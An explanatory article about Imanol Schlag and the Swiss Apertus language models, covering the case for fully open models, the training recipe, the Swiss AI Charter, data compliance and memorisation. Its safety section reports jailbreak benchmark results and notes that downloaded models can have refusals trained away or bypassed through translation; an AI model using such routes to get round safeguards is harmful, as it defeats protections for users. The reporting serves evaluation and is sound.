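# Imanol Schlag and the Apertus open language model

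## Schlag's role and his case for fully open models

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a family of large language models, AI systems that read and write text. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Anyone may download and use the models, including commercially, under a permissive licence. According to *Apertus*, the EPFL AI Center's release announcement, the same licence covers the training code, the documentation of the data and the intermediate versions saved during training.

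The model is the flagship of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that EPFL and ETH Zurich launched in December 2023. CSCS and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes of technology, fund the work, with contributions from the telecoms company Swisscom. The project mainly needs time on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. Digitec, a Swiss online shop with its own magazine, reports that the initiative has more than 800 researchers and over 20 million GPU hours a year (a GPU hour is one hour of work by one of the processors used to train AI). The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders interviewed Schlag in November 2025, and their *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the yearly grant at ten million GPU hours.

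Imanol Schlag is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center and leads Apertus together with two EPFL professors, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi. The 2025 announcement gives his title as technical lead. Besides the three leads, the technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core group of 17, dozens of further contributors and 12 advisers. Schlag estimated to Sanders and Schneier that about 20 research staff worked substantially on the model over six months and some 80 other people gave it less time. The engineering was a group effort, but the political argument for it that Schlag has made in talks and interviews is more his own.

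Schlag came to the project from research on neural network design. After an apprenticeship in informatics, he studied at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, and at St Andrews, then did a doctorate in Lugano under Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer in the field. SUPSI (2026), which hosted one of his talks, also lists research stays at Meta, Google and Microsoft. He defended his thesis in May 2023, moved to ETH Zurich that October and joined its AI Center in February 2024.

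The thesis was about fast weight programmers, networks in which one part rewrites the weights of another as the network processes input, so that the rewritten part works as a short-term memory. In the simplest version, each new item is added on top of the old ones, and the entries blur together. DeltaNet, the design for which Schlag is best known, first looks up the value already stored under a key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Schlag tells audiences "I invented the DeltaNet" and adds that some of the strongest open-weight models now use it, but his publication list marks Kazuki Irie as an equal contributor to the 2021 paper behind it, *Linear Transformers are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, with Schmidhuber as third author. Apertus has a more conventional architecture.

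### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. *Compliant by design*, a briefing from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), gives the example of a trained model assigning a high probability to "catches the worm" after "The early bird". The Apertus team pretrained its model on 15 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, and developers also use them to shape what it will refuse to do.

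In his May 2026 talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag divided developers into those that keep everything secret, those that publish only the finished parameters, and those that also publish the means of making them.

| Degree of openness | What the developer shares | Schlag's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Outputs only | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral |
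| Open-weight | The trained parameters ("weights") | Llama (Meta), DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot), Gemma (Google), GLM (Z.AI), Mistral |
| Fully open | Weights, training code, data pipeline and documentation | Apertus, Olmo (Ai2), K2 (MBZUAI), OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, SEA-LION (AI Singapore) |

Google and Mistral appear twice because they release some models and keep others private. The entry for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, looks generous. Sanders and Schneier point out that its fourth version consists largely of adapted Google and Alibaba models, whose makers do not disclose their training data. AI Singapore has since adapted Apertus as well, and that version is built on a documented model. Many people, including Jaggi, call the fully open category "open source", as does Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026).

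For someone who just wants to run a model, the difference between open-weight and fully open is small. Jaggi conceded to ti&m, a Swiss IT company, that Apertus is the same as an open-weight model in accessibility, adaptability and practical use. Full openness also lets people inspect the training data and repeat or alter the training. Few will repeat the training because it is so expensive. Schlag put the final run at 6 million GPU hours and the total, with experiments, at perhaps 10 million, which Sanders and Schneier price at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. Searching the data for a particular newspaper or medical forum costs far less, and is probably how most outsiders will benefit from the extra openness.

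### The argument for building one's own

The May talk ends with a summary of the argument. Intelligence is becoming a cheap commodity, and AI is becoming critical infrastructure, "on par with power and networks". If a country outsources AI, a foreign provider sees every query, and a foreign developer decides the model's values and what it refuses to do. The country should therefore invest in the people and machines to build, evaluate and deploy such systems on its own terms.

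An April version of Schlag's *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* had a blunter list of complaints about existing models. It called them "undemocratic" because a few private companies, mainly American and Chinese, hold the power, and "untrustworthy" because their makers hide their data practices, use illegal data and build models that nobody else can reproduce. Schlag also argued that the models leave out many languages and cultures and cannot provide the transparency required by the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The technical report, which Schlag signed with the whole team, is more careful about illegal data, saying only that open-weight models "allegedly" contain large amounts of illegal material.

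These premises support different conclusions. If AI is critical infrastructure, as important as electricity, a country wants a supply that nobody can cut off, and a closed model held by a Swiss ministry would provide that just as well as an open one. SATW's version of the infrastructure argument is that Europe plays a secondary part in developing the technology and has hardly any alternatives; it does not see individual prompts or locally installed copies of foreign models as the problem. This supports building national capacity, but not openness in particular. Even if training at home ends the dependence on foreign models, Switzerland still depends on foreign hardware. Alps runs on nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips, and SATW itself remarks that Switzerland was fortunate to buy them before the US government restricted their export.

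The premise about queries gives even less support to the case for fully open models, because the privacy of queries depends on who runs the model. The premise is true of any chatbot that runs on someone else's servers. But a hospital that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own computers sends nothing to Alibaba, and it needs neither the training data nor a Swiss model to get that protection. Full openness does not provide the protection either. Schlag's slides list Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud providers that offer Apertus, and a customer who uses it there has to trust the host, much as with any other model.

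An open-weight model comes with its maker's values and refusals built in, but users can change many of them by further training. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by a Brussels think tank, complains that users can strip the safety guardrails from open-weight models "with minimal effort". If that is right, Schlag's claim that the trainer decides the refusals is too strong for any model that people can download. But someone who retrains a model on the subjects they thought to check still can't know what the original developer did on the others. Apertus's published data and methods help with this. They include the Swiss AI Charter, the set of principles the team used to score the model's answers on controversial subjects, so users can read those principles and disagree with them.

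The case for full openness depends mostly on the remaining premise, disclosure. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens. Scientists therefore cannot tell whether such a model solved a test question or was trained on it, and publishers cannot tell whether it was trained on their archives. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the project chose Apertus because it is one of the few truly open-source models, which matters "when you need to know exactly what data was used". The legal argument for disclosure is weaker than the scientific one, since the AI Act asks developers for a public summary of their training content, which a company could supply without releasing the data.

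The need for disclosure does not by itself show that public institutions should build models. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, publishes the data and code for its Olmo models, relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power, and answers to no government. A Swiss researcher who wanted only a model open to inspection could have used Olmo, so the case for a public project depends on Schlag's other reasons. In both talks he lists autonomy in research, meaning the freedom to work on multilinguality, compliance and local values whether or not anybody else cares about them. He also lists teaching, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Schlag teaches a course on large-scale AI engineering at ETH Zurich, and SATW notes that few students anywhere get to work on a modern model during their degree. Teaching seems to be the best argument for a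 public project, and it would hold even if the resulting model were mediocre.

### Objections

Sanders and Schneier support Apertus. They were among the first to argue for "public AI", meaning AI that public bodies develop in the public interest, and they call Apertus the most advanced example of it. In Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?*, Schneier also compared AI to the railways and called Apertus "a platform that anybody can build on". But he and Sanders object that the public has no say in the project. Public employees lead it with public money and intend the model for wide use in public administration, yet by design it is largely independent of Swiss political institutions and faces less oversight than a water or electricity company. According to Sanders and Schneier, its scientists want to avoid the complication of political input and keep authority over their own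 work.

This is awkward for someone who calls private AI undemocratic. A citizen who dislikes how Apertus handles a question can inspect the model, copy it and change the copy, which is more than OpenAI allows, but has no vote on the original. The initiative says it intends to set up a democratic process with broader participation for revising the Charter. That would answer part of the complaint, but the researchers would still control the choice of training data, the budget and the release decisions. There is a case for leaving these with them, because a model that took instructions from the government of the day would hardly be more trustworthy, and Sanders and Schneier do not say how a utility-style regulator would avoid this. Jaggi says in the ti&m interview that individual companies should not settle an AI system's values on their own and that a public debate is needed, to which he hopes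 Apertus can contribute.

Others object to the cost. In *Apertus*, Herzog (2025) quotes the journalist François Pilet, who mocked the federal institutes for spending ten million francs on a model that got Chillon Castle wrong. Bosselut replied that most of the work was now done and the result was free for everyone to use. The dispute over computing time may last longer. Apertus uses a significant share of the public computing resources available, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about the allocation.

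Then there is misuse. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that open models such as Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, and that criminals can exploit the same capabilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) makes the general case that freely available models let a wider range of people automate attacks and that European regulation has gaps here. A company that runs a closed model can cut off an abusive customer. Nobody can do that with a file that people have already downloaded, and as the Centre for Future Generations stresses, nobody can recall it. (The same fact is what gives a user of open weights a secure supply. One can't have the one without the other.)

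The objection concerns the release of weights, so it applies to Llama or DeepSeek as much as to Apertus, and publishing the training data adds comparatively little to it. Apertus is also an unlikely first choice for an attacker for now, because it is worse at programming than open-weight models of similar size, but this protection weakens as the team improves the model. The technical report advises deploying the models only after extensive adaptation and additional testing, which is sensible advice for a hospital but does not stop a criminal. Schlag's slides include "communal red-teaming", in which outsiders probe a model for faults, as a stage in the release cycle, but they do not address how to recall a model once its weights are released.

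When version 1.5 came out in July 2026, Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that he described the aim as trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations of any size can build on. Such a model is good enough for some purposes, and the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents in-house. But the aim fits less well with the comparison to power and networks, because if whole economies come to run on AI, a domestic model that does much less than the foreign ones will not be able to replace them when needed. Schlag does not seem content with the present gap either. His plans for Apertus 2.0 include a model up to ten times larger, intended to bring Apertus closer to the leading open-weight models.

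One cause of that gap is that companies serving a chatbot to millions of people learn from what those people type and how they react, while an academic team that gives its model away gets almost none of this information. In September 2026 the Swiss privacy company Proton added Apertus to its assistant, Lumo, where conversations stay encrypted and users can choose to send anonymised feedback to the researchers. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) quotes Schlag calling such feedback "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". The access to users that Schlag describes as a danger in his talks also helps make commercial models good, and the Apertus team now has to find out how much of that benefit it can get from volunteers.

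## How the models were trained

The team pretrained the first Apertus models on public text. The models had no users to learn from, so the team refined their behaviour with answers that AI models wrote and other AI models graded. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the whole process, including the parts that failed, in enough detail for anyone with a comparable supercomputer to try to repeat it.

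### Architecture and optimizer

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a small network then processes each token separately. The 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. Both are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. The team also looked at "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token, but did not trust them enough to use them for the training run.

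The most unusual part of the layers is xIELU, an activation function that Schlag developed with Allen Hao Huang. An activation function sets how strongly a unit in the small network responds to its input. An earlier one, squared ReLU, returns the square of a positive input and zero for any negative one, so a unit with a negative input passes nothing on and gets no learning signal. xIELU keeps the squaring and gives the negative side a curve of its own:

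- for x > 0: xIELU(x) = a·x² + 0.5x
- for x ≤ 0: xIELU(x) = b·(eˣ − 1) − b·x + 0.5x

Each layer learns its own values of a and b. If both were 0.8, an input of 2 would give 4.2 and an input of −2 would give about −0.09. The two curves meet at zero with the same slope, so there is no kink.

Training repeats one step more than a million times. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, the software calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions (the gradient), and the optimizer decides how far to move each parameter. Because the gradient from a single batch is noisy, the usual optimizers, Adam and its variants, follow a running average in which older batches soon fade. The team used AdEMAMix, which keeps that average and adds another that fades much more slowly. Nobody had used it on a language model of this size before. The slower average makes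 AdEMAMix more sensitive to unusually large gradients, and the team capped the size of gradients at a limit so low that it applied at almost every step. They noticed no harm from this, but they do not know whether the limit had to be so low.

The learning rate scales each update to the model's weights. The common cosine schedule lowers it gradually towards the end of the run, so developers have to fix the length of the run in advance. The Apertus schedule has a short warm-up, a long constant stretch and a final cooldown, and the constant stretch can last as long as there is data and computing time. This let the team extend the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion without changing the schedule. According to Swiss AI's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, version 1.5 keeps the architecture and optimizer and adds 4 trillion tokens of training to the 8B model and 2 trillion to the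 70B.

The training text changed over five stages. For the first 5 trillion tokens, it was mostly general web pages, with some mathematics and code. From 5 to 9 trillion, the team filtered the English pages more strictly, though the 8B model skipped this stage. From 9 to 12 trillion, they added more mathematics. They then tightened the filters again, keeping the best tenth of pages in the major languages instead of the best third. For the last 1.5 trillion tokens, during the cooldown, they added Wikipedia, translated sentence pairs and examples of instructions. Throughout training, the team used the Goldfish loss, which excludes about 2% of tokens from the learning signal to keep the model from memorizing whole passages.

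The models processed at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, at a time during these stages. Afterwards the team raised the limit to 65,536 tokens in four steps, using longer documents and a collection of public-domain books.

### Testing the recipe

Before settling on the recipe, the team tested each change separately on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The baseline, a conventional design like Meta's Llama with a well-tuned cosine schedule, reached a training loss of 2.037. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The new schedule barely changed the loss (2.033), while AdEMAMix lowered it to 2.002 and xIELU to 1.997. These improvements are small. At a loss of 2.037, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.7 equally likely tokens, and xIELU reduces that number to 7.4.

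When the team combined the changes in a 3B model, their benefits added up. After 100 billion tokens, the model's loss was 1.843, compared with 1.906 for a conventional model of the same size. It reached the conventional model's final loss with 30–40% fewer tokens.

The researchers also tested the recipe against Ai2's OLMo2, because a team that chooses its own baseline can make its results look better than they are. OLMo2 is fully open, so they could train their own design on exactly the same tokens in the same order for the first 20,000 steps. The Apertus design matched OLMo2's loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. This comparison would not have been possible with Llama or Qwen, which are not fully open.

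The result is less certain for the models that the team released. The 7B replay covered 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the final run, and an early lead can shrink. The saving was also smaller for the larger model, and there was no conventional 70B run to compare with. At OLMo2's settings, the 7B version of Apertus had several sudden jumps in loss during the warm-up, though a lower learning rate would have reduced them. However, OLMo2 had a slight advantage in the comparison because its vocabulary was smaller, at 100,000 tokens against 131,000 for Apertus.

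The team chose its data in a similar way, by giving partly trained 1.5B models a short cooldown on different mixtures. The best mixture, which drew 30% of its text from a collection of educational web pages, raised average benchmark accuracy only from 44.7% to 45.4%, so the choice of web text seems to have mattered little at this scale.

### The final run

Pretraining was more stable than the team expected, and they had to undo only one major jump in loss. Later in the run, to save time, they switched some calculations from 16-bit numbers to a less precise 8-bit format called FP8, which made training about 26% faster. After roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, so they went back to an earlier saved version of the model and finished in 16 bits.

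Lowering the learning rate at the end of training, known as the cooldown, normally produces a visible improvement. It did for the 8B model, but the 70B model's loss kept falling at about the same pace and its benchmark scores did not jump. The reason is still unknown. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the 70B model's peak learning rate too low, at about a tenth of the 8B model's, and that the model had not finished learning from the previous stage's data when the cooldown began. They had no time to try other values at full scale. If they are right, the 70B model could have been better for the same computing time, which would fit their observation that the performance gap between the two Apertus models is smaller than in most other model families.

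The 70B model trained first on 2,048 of Alps's GPUs and later on 4,096. Early runs were erratic, mainly because of slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver. After the engineers dealt with these problems, each GPU processed 723 tokens a second at full scale. At that rate 15 trillion tokens take about 59 days, but the team thinks 90 days is realistic with restarts and other overheads. They estimate that in that time the processors would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which CSCS gets from hydropower.

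Schlag's figure of 6 million GPU hours for the final run leaves out those overheads. With them included, 90 days on 4,096 GPUs comes to nearly 9 million. Sanders and Schneier get their cost range of $36–100 million by assuming a commercial price of roughly $6 to $10 per GPU hour. The low end covers only the final run at the lower price, while the high end covers all 10 million hours of the project at the higher price. At these prices the whole project would cost $60–100 million. The team did not pay this, but a country without a public supercomputer might have to.

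### From text predictor to assistant

Post-training had two steps. In the first, fine-tuning, the team trained the models on about four million examples of requests with good responses, covering conversation, mathematics, programming and many languages. The team dropped datasets whose licences did not allow commercial use. They also searched the examples for names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and removed them, so that Apertus would not misidentify its developer.

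The next step trained the models to prefer better answers to worse ones. The method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), comes from EPFL. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model writes ten reference answers and a grader scores them all. The reward for any other answer is the share of those ten that it equals or beats. An answer that equals or beats eight of them gets 0.8, whatever the raw scores were, so a grader that tends to give higher scores on one subject than another does not distort the training.

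Training then makes high-ranked answers more probable and low-ranked ones less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Under the published formula and the team's average setting, answers below about 0.9 would become less likely, including our example at 0.8. For ordinary prompts, however, the team paired an answer that beat all ten references with one ranked near the bottom. DPO is a popular method that learns only which of two answers is better. In the team's tests, QRPO did about as well as DPO on the 8B model and better on the 70B.

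The grader depended on whether a prompt was controversial. The team had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B separate prompts with a factual or technical answer from those where the answer depends on one's ideology. This distinction is hard to draw. Qwen agreed with human labels 73% of the time, and the human volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of items. The sorting produced about 381,000 uncontroversial prompts and 73,000 controversial ones.

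For the uncontroversial prompts, which were five out of every six, the grader was an existing reward model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its developers had built it from Llama 3.1 and 26 million comparisons between answers, which they selected using both human and AI judgement. Schlag says in a slide that Apertus's behaviour "is trained without direct human feedback". The word "direct" makes this defensible, because the team did not pay people to rate Apertus's answers, but human preferences still influenced the model through the reward model. The slide appears under the heading of the Swiss AI Charter, and the claim is more accurate if it refers only to the controversial prompts.

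The dependence on other companies' models matters more for Schlag's wider case, because the project objects to foreign companies deciding a model's values. The answers in this step came from Apertus itself and five Llama and Qwen models, and both graders were also Llama or Qwen models. Anyone can download these models and rerun the grading, but nobody outside Meta and Alibaba can inspect the data that shaped how they grade. Their grading has partly influenced Apertus's values.

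### The Swiss AI Charter

The team wrote its own standard, the Swiss AI Charter, for controversial prompts. The charter is a little over two pages long and has eleven articles. It draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Some articles would suit any chatbot, like those on accurate answers, courtesy and preventing harm. Others deal with collective decisions, long-term consequences and the limits of professional advice. Article 10, on human agency, requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority" always remain with humans and that the AI not develop interests of its own, including "self-preservation or power-seeking".

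The approach follows Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which an AI model grades answers against written principles. Qwen3-32B received the full Charter, a question and an answer, and had to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without explaining itself. The team did not simply take the number it chose. They averaged all nine numbers, weighted by the probability that Qwen gave to each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 would produce a score of 7.5. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to put them in order, and QRPO used the results. (Schlag's slides mention "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models" as judges, but the technical report names only Qwen3-32B in this role.)

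To check Qwen as a judge, the team had it make a good answer worse in stages and tested whether its scores fell accordingly. Because Qwen both degraded the answers and scored them, the test shows that it is fairly consistent, but not that it understands the Charter as a Swiss reader would. The team reports no comparison with human ratings on this point.

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the Charter itself, recruiting them through an online survey platform and an ETH laboratory. About 88% passed a basic attention check. Each respondent rated how far chatbots should follow each of the eleven articles. Average agreement was 97.3%, excluding neutral answers, although the separate rates for the eleven articles average about 96%. The team concludes that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values".

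That is more than the survey can support. Hardly anyone would say that a chatbot should be inaccurate or rude, and people in Norway or Japan might well agree with the principles just as strongly. Disagreement starts when principles conflict, for example when a frank answer about a religion offends its followers, but the respondents saw no such cases. When the team asked them to rank the eleven articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead and collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the articles, near the bottom. Most importantly, the respondents judged the principles without seeing any answers from Apertus, so their approval doesn't show whether the model follows them.

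### Safety and bias

The principle of preventing harm had the strongest support in the survey, with 91% saying that a chatbot should always follow it. The team tested its models on HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The score is roughly the percentage of attempts that get a harmful answer. The 70B model scored 10.3 on plain requests and 36.2 with jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to get round a model's refusals.

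| Model | HarmBench overall (lower is better) | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | Fully open |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.6 | Open-weight |
| OLMo2 32B | 22.5 | Fully open |
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | Fully open |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | Fully open |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | Open-weight |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | Open-weight |

Apertus's weakness against jailbreaks is partly deliberate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make the models resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away. They leave that protection to whoever deploys the model. Their reasoning holds for a criminal with a copy of the weights, but it is weaker for a school that offers Apertus on its website, where pupils can type in a jailbreak but can't retrain the model. EuroLLM and OLMo2 are just as easy to download, and both resisted jailbreaks better.

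The team relied on filtering the pretraining data, reasoning that safety training alone cannot stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge it has learned. The filters removed toxic language, personal details and the pages of site owners who had opted out, but none screened for dangerous technical knowledge. The researchers also tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing they thought should delay the release.

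Safety training often works worse outside English, and translating a harmful request can be enough to get an answer. Apertus does not seem to have this problem in the twelve languages of LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety test. On crime, for example, the 70B model had a severity score of 39.1 in English and 40.8 in Bengali, where lower is better. The scores are not especially good in any of the twelve languages, which are a small fraction of those in the models' training data.

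Apertus had middling results on bias. The 70B model scored 67.4 on BBQ, an English test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes about age, gender, ethnicity and similar traits when it answers questions. That was close to most fully open models but below OLMo2 32B (76.6) and Qwen3-32B (78.4). It scored 70.3 on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises veiled hostility towards minorities. This was lower than every open-weight model in the comparison and the 8B Apertus. The models rarely produced toxic text unprompted.

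Journalists found similar stereotypes in December 2025 for Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. When they asked Apertus to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. When they asked for a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described Maria Rodriguez, a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman. Its answers about gender and sexual orientation were much the same as ChatGPT's, with emotional words for women and gay people and words about competence for men, though it added that "every person is unique". We can't tell from a few prompts how often this happens, and BBQ is the better measure, but the answers show what a middling BBQ score can look like in use.

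Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the team had filtered the data before training but had not corrected the outputs afterwards, and that the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity. A filter for toxic text was unlikely to prevent the stereotype of Maria Rodriguez, the Puerto Rican cleaner, because it comes from how often such pages appear, and no single page need be offensive. The stereotype is not typically Swiss and probably came from American web pages.

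## What data compliance means and what it costs

Apertus was trained on web pages, and most of the people they belong to never agreed to help train an AI system. In the EPFL AI Center's announcement, Schlag calls Apertus the first model of its kind with multilingualism, transparency and compliance as "foundational design principles". The team uses "data compliance" to mean using only openly available data, honouring opt-outs and licences, and removing personal data. They mainly had the EU's AI Act in mind. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the Act covers any general-purpose model offered in the EU.

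### What the law asks for

Article 53 of the Act gives developers two duties concerning training data, both in force since August 2025. First, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with any reservation of rights under the 2019 copyright directive. That directive lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out. Second, they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help rightsholders judge how far a developer respected the conditions for lawful mining.

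Article 53 exempts open-source models from some other paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, but not from the duties on copyright and the summary. Apertus's developers therefore have the same duties on these points as OpenAI has for ChatGPT. Neither duty requires a developer to ask permission or to pay. A developer can comply while using the work of millions of people who have never heard of the Article, provided it finds and respects any objections.

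### Opt-outs with hindsight

Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should avoid. But AI developers train on collections going back many years, and those who check for opt-outs at all usually check only at the time of crawling. So a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 may still have its 2019 articles in an old collection.

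The Apertus team applied websites' January 2025 robots.txt files to pages from older crawls. They checked the million English sites and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text. If a site's file blocked all crawlers, or any crawler on a list from 11 organisations including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they deleted the site's pages from every crawl since 2013. This shrank the main English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, about 8%, and the multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion, about 4%.

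The rule that one blocked crawler is enough makes a real difference. In a count by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 18% of the deleted English documents came from sites that had not blocked OpenAI's crawler, the one that sites block most often. (The count covers only 2.2 million documents, far too few to hold 400 billion tokens, so it probably comes from a sample.)

The team was much less generous to site owners who had stated no preference. If a site had no robots.txt file, or the team could not reach it, they treated its text as usable. A blogger who had never heard of AI crawlers therefore counts as consenting, and so does the owner of a site that went offline in 2020. The team did not check sites below the top million. They also could not act on objections made after January 2025, eight months before the release, though any project needs a cut-off date.

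Schlag's slides say that Apertus respects the "AI opt-out preferences of authors", but robots.txt expresses the preferences of whoever runs the website. A novelist cannot use it to withdraw a chapter that a fan has copied onto a forum. Apertus's training data may also include paywalled articles. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, cites a report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl, the archive that supplied most of Apertus's web text, ignored paywalls. Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers are excluded regardless, but those that relied only on a paywall may not be.

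The technical report also says that the team limited itself to "permissively-licensed data". That describes the program code, which came from collections filtered by licence, but not the web pages, most of which are presumably under ordinary copyright. The team used those because nobody had objected. Even so, the retroactive filter seems to be the project's most useful contribution here, because any developer working from old crawls could copy it and it removes only a few percent of the text.

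### Personal data, toxic text and licences

To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with placeholders. These are easy to find because they follow fixed patterns, unlike names, home addresses and medical histories. If a forum post described someone's illness and included an email address, the team's method would replace the address but leave the rest of the post in the data. The team skipped mathematics and code because the search produced too many false matches there.

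The toxicity filter covered nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. For each, the team trained a classifier on labelled examples of abuse and prejudice, then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. This rule is crude because it removes the same share of documents from a language with little toxic text as from one with a lot.

The team also did not apply the filter to two collections of educational pages, which supplied nearly all the English web text for the first 5 trillion and last 3 trillion tokens of the 70B model's training. They reasoned that selecting pages for educational value already excludes most abuse. That is plausible, although educational pages can contain prejudice without crude language.

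The team applied a stricter standard to post-training data, one that most of the web pages used in pretraining would have failed. A dataset's licence had to allow both redistribution and commercial use. The team dropped anything with an unclear licence or a "share-alike" condition, which requires people who share their own versions to do so under the same terms. Many of these datasets combine older ones, and compilers sometimes attach a licence they have no right to give, so the team also checked the component datasets. They excluded material from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

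### The Goldfish loss

A model trained on a passage many times may reproduce it verbatim, which creates a copyright problem even if the developer obtained the text lawfully. Companies often deal with this afterwards by training the model to refuse or by blocking certain outputs. Users of a downloadable model can remove such protections, so the Apertus team tried to prevent the model from memorizing passages verbatim.

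The Goldfish loss averages the model's error over only some of the tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the prediction counts and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of predictions that count. The model still reads a left-out token as context for later ones, but training never corrects its prediction of that token.

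To decide whether to leave out a token, the software multiplies together the identification numbers of the 50 tokens up to that point. It reduces the product to a position in a long table of random numbers between 0 and 1, a procedure called hashing. If the number there is below 0.02, the token does not count, which happens on average for one token in 50.

A 500-token passage therefore loses about ten tokens. If the passage appears 128 times in the training data, the same 50 tokens lead to the same place in the table, so the software leaves out the same ten tokens every time. The first 49 tokens are an exception, because their window includes whatever came before the passage. To recite the passage, the model has to guess all ten. If it had an even chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

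The technical report is inconsistent about how tokens are selected to be dropped. Its main text describes the selection as "randomly sampled for each batch". With a fresh random selection each time, any given token would drop out in only two or three of the 128 repetitions, and the model could learn it from the rest. But the algorithm in the appendix fills the table once and reuses it, and the discussion of failures calls the selection deterministic, so the wording in the main text looks like a mistake.

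The Goldfish loss showed no sign of harming performance. The team trained Llama-style models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, with and without the loss. The two smaller models did about as well either way, and the largest did slightly better with it on nearly every test, though that may be luck.

### Does Apertus memorise?

The team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the finished models the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the original that reappears in the right order, with gaps allowed. Two unrelated texts score well above zero because they share common words.

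The 70B model's score was 0.175 on passages it had never been trained on and 0.180 on those it had been trained on 128 times. The longest unbroken match grew from about five tokens to six. These figures come from sampling, where the model picks its next token partly by chance. When it always picked the most likely token, it tended to repeat itself, which could have hidden memorisation, so it was sensible to test both methods.

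No one trained a 70B model without the Goldfish loss for comparison. The smaller Llama-style models offer a partial comparison, since those trained without the Goldfish loss recited passages and those trained with it mostly did not. The largest of the models trained with it still memorised slightly more at the highest repetition counts.

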